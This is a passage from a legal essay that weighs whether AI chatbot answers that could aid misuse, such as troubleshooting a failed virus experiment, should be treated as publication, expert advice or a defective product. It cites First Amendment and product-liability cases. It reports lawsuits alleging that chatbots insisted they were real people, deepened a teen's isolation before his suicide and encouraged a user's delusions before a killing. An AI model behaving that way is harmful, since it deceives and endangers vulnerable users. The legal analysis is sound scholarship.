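The board examined revised versions in March and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made the results clearer, including that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The board also heard more about how the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the government had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

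*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, which is closer to how governments treat dangerous materials.

The review's strengths were that experts read the papers closely and could change their minds when they learned more. But the process took most of a year for two papers, and no provider could give each of its model's answers that much attention. At most, a provider can review the model as a whole in advance, along with a policy on what it may discuss.

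Releasing an open-weight model fits the publication view better, because the developer makes one irreversible decision and everyone gets the same model. It is unclear whether the US government could forbid such a release. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a computer program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a long list of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, so the argument for protecting them seems weaker.

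### The withheld cryptographic findings

AI companies have recently had to decide, as authors do, whether to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using the Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The company published the findings and noted that they did not affect any systems in use.

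Anthropic made a different choice in December. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, it and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

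Here the companies were acting as authors, and review before release suited the situation. They had specific results and time to take advice, and one decision could cover every reader. They could also warn people without revealing the attacks, by urging everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. The biosecurity board had hoped for a similar compromise with the H5N1 papers, but flu researchers needed some of the details it wanted to remove.

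Withholding the findings didn't remove the danger, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and another model could rediscover them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Scientists who withhold a paper don't normally have to worry that someone else could get the same findings by asking the tool that produced them.

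### Whether a model's output is speech

The publication view has the most legal force if a model's output counts as speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment probably protects it. They base this on the rights of the company and its users, not the model. The company may have a right to shape the output through training, but they put more weight on the users, who have a right to receive information and often use a model's answers to create their own speech.

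This argument is attractive in cases such as a law against AI-generated criticism of the government, which would interfere with what citizens could read and write even if no person had composed the criticism. The usual exceptions for libel and for helping criminals would still apply, so constitutional protection would not make every answer lawful.

If this view is right, a law that banned answers on a particular subject would normally face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, but it would be harder to write a law that blocked dangerous answers to question (c) without also blocking useful answers to questions (a) and (b).

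Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that speech is protected only when someone with First Amendment rights is communicating, and that no such person is communicating when a model generates an answer. The company built a system that can produce text on almost any subject and from almost any viewpoint. Its staff do not know what a particular user will receive, so the answer is not their message. It is not the user's message either, because the user is asking the question.

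Salib worries that constitutional protection would make it very difficult to pass laws against catastrophic AI risks. He accepts that people use AI to help them speak and that some regulations could interfere with this. But he would protect AI as a tool for speech, which would give it less protection than speech itself receives.

His argument is strong on the company's rights and on question (c), since nobody at the company is trying to express an opinion about a stranger's failed experiment. It is less convincing on users' rights. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court protected readers without deciding whether the senders had rights, although the propaganda in that case had human authors.

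US courts have not settled the dispute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a social media company's choices about which posts to display. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that this protection might not apply if the company handed those choices over to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in another Florida case.

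### An answer for one person

Even if a model's answer is speech, it differs from a book in ways that matter for misuse. A book is public, so critics can point out its errors and governments can prepare for the dangers it reveals. This was a large part of the argument for publishing the H5N1 papers. Usually only the user sees an answer to question (c), so public health officials learn nothing from it.

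A model also writes its answer for a particular user. A textbook author has to guess where readers will go wrong, but a model can respond to the problem a user describes. If the advice fails, the user can report the result and ask again. The Fourth Circuit found *Hit Man* so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". A chatbot comes much closer to being a present instructor than a book can. The judges' concern for publishers with large and varied audiences also applies less to an answer written for one person.

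Finally, the user is usually the first person to read a particular answer, since the provider's employees write policies and rate only sample answers. This would make it hard to prove that the provider intended the answer to help a criminal. But it also makes it harder for the provider to claim the freedom that courts give editors to choose what to print.

Supporters of the publication view can reply that reference librarians also give private answers to individuals. A librarian asks what the reader is looking for, suggests sources and helps again if those sources are no use. In an experiment published in 1976, Robert Hauptman visited 13 libraries and asked for information about making a bomb that could blow up a suburban house. None of the librarians refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman considered this irresponsible, but many librarians believe they should help people find information without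 judging their reasons.

Search engines also answer individuals, and no editor reads each page of results. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment protected a Chinese search engine's decision to leave pro-democracy material out of its results. So an answer can be protected even if it is private, tailored and unread by any editor.

This is a good reply for question (a), and for question (b) if it asks only for a list of papers. It is less persuasive when a model writes the answer itself, because librarians and search engines mainly direct people to what others have written.

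### The difference between pointing and composing

A regional court in Munich relied on this difference in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Two related publishing companies complained that overviews had falsely linked them to scams. In May 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

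Under earlier German decisions, a search engine that helps people find other websites has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. Judges reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that search engines could not be expected to check every page.

The Munich court ruled that this protection did not extend to the overviews. Besides displaying links, they gave answers in new words and with a new structure, advised the reader what to do, and made claims that did not appear in any of the linked sources. The court considered Google responsible because it offered the AI system and controlled how it worked. Google could compare the overviews with their sources, and people could still search the web without them.

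Google argued that users could follow the links and check the claims themselves. The court replied that the overviews made sense on their own, so readers had little reason to check, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to verify everything. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also reasoned that victims might otherwise have no legal remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

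Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, regards the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Google responded that the overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Xpert.Digital quotes a plan to appeal.

The ruling concerned false statements about businesses, so it does not show that a provider would be liable for accurate information that someone later misused. But it makes it harder for a provider to claim that an answer it composed only points to other people's work. Treating the provider more like an author than a librarian might not change much in the United States, where an author who provides accurate information without intending to help a criminal is rarely liable.

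The distinction matters most for question (c). A librarian could direct the user to a manual on growing viruses, but no existing publication explains why this user's experiment failed. The model has to work that out from what the user says.

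## The view that the model is a consulting expert

When an experiment keeps failing, a scientist will often ask someone who has done it before. A consultant listens to what happened, suggests a cause, and suggests another if the first is wrong. On the consultant view, a chatbot that answers question (c), about the virus that would not grow, does the same job, so its provider should owe a consultant's duties.

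The model can tailor its advice by applying general knowledge to the user's own situation, which Claudia Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, describes as what people have always wanted from experts. It can also point out a misunderstanding before the user loses a month's work to it. The user relies on the answer, often without being able to check it, because someone who could check it would have had less reason to ask.

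The consultant view also has a practical advantage because advisers, unlike publishers, can treat each client differently. A consultant can help a vaccine laboratory with a difficult virus and turn away a stranger who mentions a grudge.

### What a human adviser owes

The details vary between professions, but advisers commonly owe their clients competence, loyalty and confidentiality, and they must refuse to help with a crime.

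Competence means having the skill of an ordinary practitioner and referring the client to someone else when a problem is beyond that skill. A provider can test its model one subject at a time, and some models already score higher than most experts on written tests of virology troubleshooting. Making a model stay within its competence is harder. Human consultants usually advise only in their own field, but a chatbot will attempt questions on almost any subject unless its developer has trained it not to.

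Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own. A provider could largely meet this standard by refusing payments to recommend products and by not designing its chatbot to keep lonely people talking. These choices concern how the company makes money and have little to do with weapons.

Confidentiality is harder to fit to this view. A provider can keep conversations away from advertisers, but it can't promise that nobody will look at them, because searching its logs is one of its main defences against misuse. Human advisers don't promise complete secrecy either. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and many states expect therapists to act on some threats against other people. But a provider searches everyone's conversations to find the alarming ones, whereas these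 advisers have usually already heard something alarming when they break a confidence.

The duty that matters most for misuse is refusing to help with a crime. Under the same model rules, a lawyer may explain the legal consequences of a client's plan but may not assist with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The association added in a 2020 opinion that a lawyer who knows of facts that indicate a high probability of crime must ask further questions before continuing. A developer could similarly train a model to ask the user in question (c) about the laboratory and the purpose of the work. However, a human consultant would probably also sign a contract with the laboratory and might visit it, while a model usually has only the user's word.

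### Teaching a known person

US law already treats instructing a particular person differently from publishing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Congress asked for a study of bomb-making instructions. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) concluded that the government clearly could punish a teacher who intended a particular student, or a small group, to use the lessons for crime. The department was less certain that the government could punish an author who wanted to help criminals in general. It thought so, but expected that purpose to be hard to prove if the author had no dealings with any particular reader.

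The department relied partly on tax cases. Several defendants who had taught groups of people how to hide income claimed First Amendment protection under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). That decision protects people who advocate breaking the law unless they intend to provoke imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Courts rejected the argument because these defendants had supplied a method. The department pointed out that if *Brandenburg* applied, nobody could be guilty of teaching someone in October to cheat on a tax return due in April. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes similar rulings against people who gave instructions for making illegal drugs and bombs.

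The 1999 law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, now section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, contains two separate offences:

- **Intent.** It is a crime to teach people how to make or use such a weapon, or to distribute information about it, with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The offender need not know who the readers are.
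- **Knowledge.** It is also a crime to give a person the same kind of information knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. The offender need not want the crime to happen.

The maximum sentence for either offence is 20 years. The law applies to companies as well as individuals, and its definition of weapons of mass destruction includes biological weapons.

An earlier version, which the Senate approved in 1995, would have covered anyone who "intends or knows" that the information will be used for crime. That wording might have applied to the publisher of a popular chemistry manual, who could be fairly sure that some reader would eventually misuse it. The final law requires knowledge of a particular recipient's plan, as the Justice Department had recommended.

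Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to bomb a building, and the chatbot explains how to make the bomb. A human instructor who did this would be guilty under the knowledge offence. The provider's position is less clear, because a company normally knows what its employees know, and no employee has read this conversation. I think showing that the company knew about the plan would require more than the model having processed the user's message.

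 That changes if the provider's filters flag the conversation, a reviewer reads it and the company keeps answering.

This gives providers an unfortunate reason not to check on their users. Courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but a company that never built a review system might have suspected nothing about a particular user. The law also doesn't help against an attacker who hides the plan and claims to be a student.

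### Expert advice to terrorist groups

Another federal law forbids giving "material support" to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. Besides money and weapons, the ban covers "training" and "expert advice or assistance". *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* quotes the law's definitions, under which training means teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice means advice that draws on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

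In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court heard a challenge from people who wanted to advise two such groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, on peaceful activities such as using international law to resolve disputes. The Court accepted that the ban restricted speech based on its content, but upheld it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group seem more legitimate.

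The definitions fit the three example questions quite well. An answer to question (a) gives general knowledge about a disease, while an answer to question (c) applies specialised knowledge to a particular problem. If the government can forbid giving a terrorist group expert advice on peaceful negotiation, it can presumably also forbid giving it expert advice on growing a virus.

But the ban in *Holder* covers only advisers who know that the group is on the government's list or engages in terrorism, and it leaves people free to speak independently in the group's favour. A chatbot's user is usually a stranger who isn't on any such list. *Holder* therefore strongly supports refusing clients known to be dangerous, but it is a weak precedent for deciding what to tell everyone else.

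### Who the professional would be

Haupt would start with the rules that already govern human advisers, including licensing, malpractice liability and duties of loyalty, and adjust them where they do not fit. Haupt borrows a point from another legal scholar, Jack Balkin, that the problem is usually the people who build and use a technology, and concludes that rules for AI advice should focus on the relationship between the people involved. This works best when a doctor uses an AI system to advise a patient, because the doctor already has a licence and a duty of care. When a member of the public asks a chatbot directly, there may be no professional in the relationship.

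In *AI Malpractice*, Bryan Choi (2024) asks whether the people who build AI models should face the same kind of liability as doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, while in a malpractice case it decides whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice. The malpractice standard leaves more room for experts to disagree.

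Choi would reserve this treatment for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and is vital to society. Building a model requires judgment, especially in choosing the training data and methods, and some harm is unavoidable. But Choi did not think society depended on AI yet, so courts could impose strict liability without depriving people of an essential service. The courts could later switch to ordinary negligence where experts agree on good practice, and to the malpractice standard where the work still depends on judgment.

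Hundreds of millions of people now use AI every week, so "later" may come soon. But a customary standard would be risky for misuse controls. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so if they all weakened their safeguards, they could lower the standard that courts hold them to.

William Marks focuses on trust in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. Marks argues that a company can take on fiduciary duties through how it markets and designs a chatbot, how the chatbot presents itself, and how users rely on it. The duties would fall on the company that offered the chatbot to the user, would cover only what the chatbot undertook to do, and would apply even if the terms of service disclaimed them.

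Under this test, a company that sold a chatbot as an expert laboratory adviser would struggle to deny responsibility for its advice. Responsibility would be less clear if a general chatbot happened to answer question (c). But Marks is mainly concerned with companies that betray their users' trust, and misuse involves a user who abuses the trust of the company.

### Counselling without supplying

Doctors can help patients who are doing something illegal. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (April 2026), Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon point out that US doctors can face prosecution for prescribing drugs such as heroin, but no federal law stops them from counselling patients who use these drugs. Professional guidelines encourage doctors to explain to these patients how to reduce the danger.

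Etkin and Joralemon would apply the same distinction to chatbots. A chatbot should explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, a powerful opioid that often contaminates other drugs, but not how to make methamphetamine. It should also refer users to addiction specialists. They consider blanket refusal unsafe because it may drive people to worse sources, and some users are too ashamed to ask a doctor.

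For pathogens and explosives, the proposal is clear at the extremes. A model should tell people how to avoid an infection or what to do if they find an old shell in a field, and it should not help anyone build a weapon. The cases between them are harder. Advice on testing drugs is useful mainly to people who want to avoid harm, but advice on question (c) could be equally useful to a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and the wording of the question may not show which of them is asking.

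The drug proposal also depends on privacy. Etkin and Joralemon want developers to study overall patterns instead of tracking individual users, since people who fear surveillance may not ask for help. A provider that followed this advice for biology would find it harder to notice one account making a long series of suspicious requests. The two cases may justify different rules, because a drug user mostly risks one life and an attacker with a virus could threaten thousands.

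### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have tried to apply professional rules directly to chatbots. *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals", including those in medicine and engineering.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who specialises in AI, examined an earlier version in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). That version barred a company from letting its chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Anyone harmed could sue, and the company would still be liable if it had told users that they were talking to a machine.

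Roberts objected that the bill went far beyond impersonation. An operator could be liable even if its chatbot said it was not a lawyer, and the bill did not define "substantive" or "permit". He expected companies to disable useful features, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. The bill also exempted developers that license their models to other companies, even though the developer often controls the model's training and safeguards. Roberts would have preferred a narrower law against falsely claiming to hold a licence.

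The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Rules Committee on 5 June without a full Senate vote, as it had the previous June. LegiScan lists no later action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the two-year session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

The bill would probably do little about dangerous answers even if it passed. Nobody needs a professional licence to advise a colleague on growing a virus, so an answer to question (c) might not count as unlicensed practice. A parent who followed question (a) with questions about a sick child would be much closer to asking for medical advice.

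### Good advice to the wrong client

This mismatch is part of a larger problem with the analogy. Malpractice law is meant to protect clients from bad advice. When someone uses a model to prepare an attack, the advice may be excellent and the client satisfied, while the victims are people who never consulted the model. A duty of competence alone would require the model to give the attacker better help.

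Courts sometimes let strangers sue a professional. In some states, for example, a doctor who fails to warn a patient that a medicine causes drowsiness may be liable to someone the patient later hits with a car. But these are exceptions, and judges have been cautious about allowing such suits because a professional who must worry about everyone else may serve the client less well.

Supporters of the consultant view can reasonably reply that doctors and lawyers are the wrong comparison. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount". If an engineer's warnings about a danger to life are overruled, the engineer must notify the client and any appropriate authority. Engineers therefore already have duties to strangers. A provider could adopt the same priority without waiting for a court to impose it.

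Enforcement would still be difficult. A professional board can revoke a dangerous engineer's licence, and the engineer's clients can hire someone else. A model has no licence, and the threat of losing one would not deter it. A regulator could license the provider instead, but suspending a popular model would cut off millions of blameless users. An open-weight model may have no provider to suspend.

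A human consultant also sees more of the project. Someone planning an attack can divide the work among several accounts or several companies' models, so that no provider sees enough to become suspicious. The attacker could try this with human experts too, but finding and deceiving a series of virologists would take much longer.

### Free speech for professionals

One reason to call a chatbot a professional was that states have long regulated what professionals tell their clients. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes that reason much weaker. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talked with her clients, argued that the ban violated her right to free speech. Lower courts had upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct.

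On 31 March the justices ruled eight to one for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it a treatment, and that the First Amendment protects licensed professionals much as it protects everyone else. The law also favoured one viewpoint, since it let counsellors support a client's identity but not help a client try to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

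So if a model's answers count as speech, a state would gain little by classifying them as professional advice. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin describe companies already using the decision to challenge technology laws in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (2026). RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, argued that a New York law restricting such software regulates advice. New York replied that the law targets illegal price-fixing. By mid-July, the court had not ruled on RealPage's request to block the law.

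Some rules on dangerous answers should be less open to constitutional challenge. Gorsuch accepted that governments may restrict speech that is closely tied to a crime, which describes section 842(p) well. He also distinguished malpractice suits, because a plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, so speakers aren't liable for speech that harms nobody. A lawsuit after an attack would therefore face fewer constitutional obstacles than a law forbidding a whole subject in advance.

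Courts might also uphold a ban on a subject. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law which restricts the content of professional speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". A law against helping unvetted people grow dangerous viruses would not favour a viewpoint in any public debate. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, asked on SCOTUSblog whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising patients to commit suicide, and suggested that such a law might pass even strict scrutiny because saving lives is a compelling interest. A narrow law on biological weapons could pass for the same reason.

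The exception for speech tied to a crime would be hard to apply to question (c), because growing a virus is often lawful. The answer becomes part of a crime only if the user is planning one, and the provider may have no way to tell.

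## The view that a chatbot is a product with a maker

People injured when a car's brakes fail can sue the company that built the car, whether or not they own it. In most US states, they don't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the car was defective and that the defect hurt them. On the product view, a chatbot is a manufactured product like a car, and its maker should be legally responsible for defects in its design and warnings.

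The publication and consultant views both lead to a dispute over how to classify a chatbot's answer, which the First Amendment may protect if it is speech. A plaintiff with a product claim points to decisions the company made before anyone typed a question, such as releasing a chatbot without checking users' ages. A court may be able to judge those decisions without settling whether the chatbot's words were speech or professional advice. Product law also protects bystanders, so the victims of an attack would not need to have been clients.

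Lawyers developed this approach in suits against social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs instead blamed features such as endless scrolling. Lawyers have since used the same strategy in suits over AI chatbots.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it.

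Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She objected both to what the characters had written and to how the company had built the app. The app did not confirm users' ages, and users could not exclude indecent content. The characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many insisted that they were real people.

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. They argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the app's output, and that product law did not cover the app because it was a service. They also denied having a special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him.

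Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. But some courts distinguish an app from the ideas it carries. In one Florida case, a judge treated the Lyft app as a product after a person hit by a Lyft driver sued, alleging that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that although the conversations may have done the harm, only the alleged design defects had made them possible.

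Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how the two were alike.

Conway also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care without any special relationship. By releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model. A similar argument might apply to a developer whose model another company builds into its own chatbot.

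In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties settled in January 2026. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that the parties to a similar Colorado case reported an agreement in principle the same month.

### What an early ruling settles

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would justify a remedy. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. She left open whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output, and the case settled before she had to decide. Other courts can follow her reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

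Critics doubt that the reasoning will last. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case overview, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

Several later rulings have depended on other points. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order was mainly administrative, and it paused arguments over whether the claims were legally sound. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, therefore seem to go too far when they take the grouping as a sign that courts are willing to accept product claims.

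A social media case shows that plaintiffs may not have to prove that a chatbot is a product. In 2023 the judge in charge of a large group of California suits ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs argue that the companies had designed them negligently. In March 2026 a jury in one of those suits found Meta and YouTube negligent. Lawyers suing AI companies now often argue both that a chatbot is a defective product and that the company was negligent. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, lists design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the negligence claims could survive even if a court decided that ChatGPT was a service.

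Google, too, has contested the product label. In a suit over a user's suicide, it argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that Google's design choices had made its Gemini chatbot dangerous and that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

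### Two tests for a defective design

Strict product liability is narrower than the strict liability for dangerous activities that some scholars want for advanced AI, because the plaintiff must still show a defect. US courts use two main tests for a design defect. California's supreme court allowed plaintiffs to rely on either one in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A ladder that collapses under a person of normal weight fails this test, and jurors can decide that without an engineer's testimony. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, argue that ChatGPT also fails it, as Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

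Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states put the burden on the plaintiff, who must identify a reasonable alternative design.

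### A missing biology filter

Suppose a provider runs a capable model without any filter for dangerous biology questions. A user gets good advice on question (c), about the virus that would not grow, and later causes an outbreak. The victims sue, claiming that the missing filter was a design defect.

In one sense, the chatbot passes the consumer expectation test, because the user expected help and got it. The victims could reply that ordinary people expect a commercial chatbot not to help strangers with biological weapons, especially when companies advertise their safeguards. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors have experience with virology filters.

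The risk-utility test is a better fit. Several large developers already run filters for dangerous requests, so a provider without one could hardly argue that they are infeasible. The harder issue is how much a filter reduces the model's usefulness. Anthropic has loosened one model's filters for this reason, and a jury would have to weigh the blocked requests against the danger.

Whether a provider can reasonably leave out the filter depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the filter would cost $5 million a year, including the value of the good answers it would block, and that an outbreak would do $10 billion of damage. If the filter lowers the yearly chance of an outbreak by 1 in 1,000, it prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, and leaving it out looks unreasonable. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, it prevents only $1 million, and the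 provider has a good defence. I doubt that anyone can yet estimate this risk to within a factor of ten.

The victims would also have to show that the filter would have made a difference. If the attacker could have got the same help from a textbook or a rival's chatbot, the provider would argue that its design did not affect the outcome.

A filter is a weak alternative design for an open-weight model, since users can run the model without it. The victims could instead argue that the developer should have removed dangerous material from the training data. The developer could answer that this would make the model less useful to honest scientists. It might also blame whoever modified the model, since a major change after sale often relieves the original maker of liability, unless the maker should have foreseen the change.

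A failure-to-warn claim would do little for these victims. In Garcia's case, a warning could have changed what happened, because she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. But an attacker who asks question (c) already hopes the answer is dangerous. Warnings are also a weak excuse for a maker that could have fixed the problem. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, compares AI disclaimers to a car company announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them.

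### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over harm the systems cause.

Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Individuals, state attorneys general, and the US Attorney General could all sue. The National Law Review points out that the bill would cover suits filed after it became law even if the harm occurred earlier, which might be unfair to companies that could not have known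 the rules. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in June 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passed, plaintiffs would still have to prove that a missing filter was a defect, and companies could invoke the First Amendment, which no ordinary law can override.

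The European Union has gone further by including software and AI systems in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may also have to distinguish a chatbot from what it writes.

### A criminal between maker and victim

Garcia's suit and most of those against OpenAI allege that a chatbot harmed its users. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 included some examples of violence against others, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies false claims of safety as the main charge. In a weapons attack, by contrast, the user deliberately harms someone else.

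Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as an intervening cause, which frees the people who made it possible from liability. But they make an exception for crimes the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a company that sells a lock any burglar can open can't escape responsibility just by blaming the burglar.

Two cases about fertiliser show how hard this exception can be to use. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the centre's owner sued companies that had allegedly made fertiliser used in the bomb. The owner proposed a safer design, with an additive that would have made the fertiliser harder to turn into an explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claims. It held that the companies had no duty to prevent the bombing and that the bombers' actions broke the link between the product and the harm.

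Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing lost a similar case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). Another appeals court considered the bombing unforeseeable, partly because such a bomb seemed hard to make. It also held that the fertiliser was as safe as farmers, its ordinary buyers, expected.

An AI developer would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Several developers, including Anthropic, have said that they could not rule out their models helping people make weapons. A company that published such a warning could not easily tell a jury that nobody saw the danger coming. The difficulty of making a weapon would also be a poor defence if the product had reduced that difficulty.

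Unfortunately, this means a developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities creates evidence that victims can use against it. A developer that never tests could plead ignorance, although a court might judge it by what a reasonable company would have discovered.

Guns are a more difficult comparison for plaintiffs. Even before Congress gave the gun industry broad protection in 2005, courts mostly refused to call guns defective, because a gun that fires accurately at an innocent person has worked as designed. AI companies have no such protection, but a chatbot that answers question (c) correctly has also worked, at least from the user's point of view. OpenAI has made a related argument in the Florida State University shooting cases, denying liability for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

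The Soelberg suits fall between Garcia's case and a deliberate attack. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. A suit in state court concerns her death and one in federal court concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge made a procedural ruling, refusing to pause the federal suit while the state one went ahead, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If the state suit succeeds, it would show that a chatbot's maker can be liable for a user's violence against someone else. It would be less help to the victims of a planned attack, because Soelberg's chatbot allegedly helped create the beliefs that led him to kill, whereas the attacker who asks question (c) has already decided what to do.

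### Whether a design claim can avoid judging content

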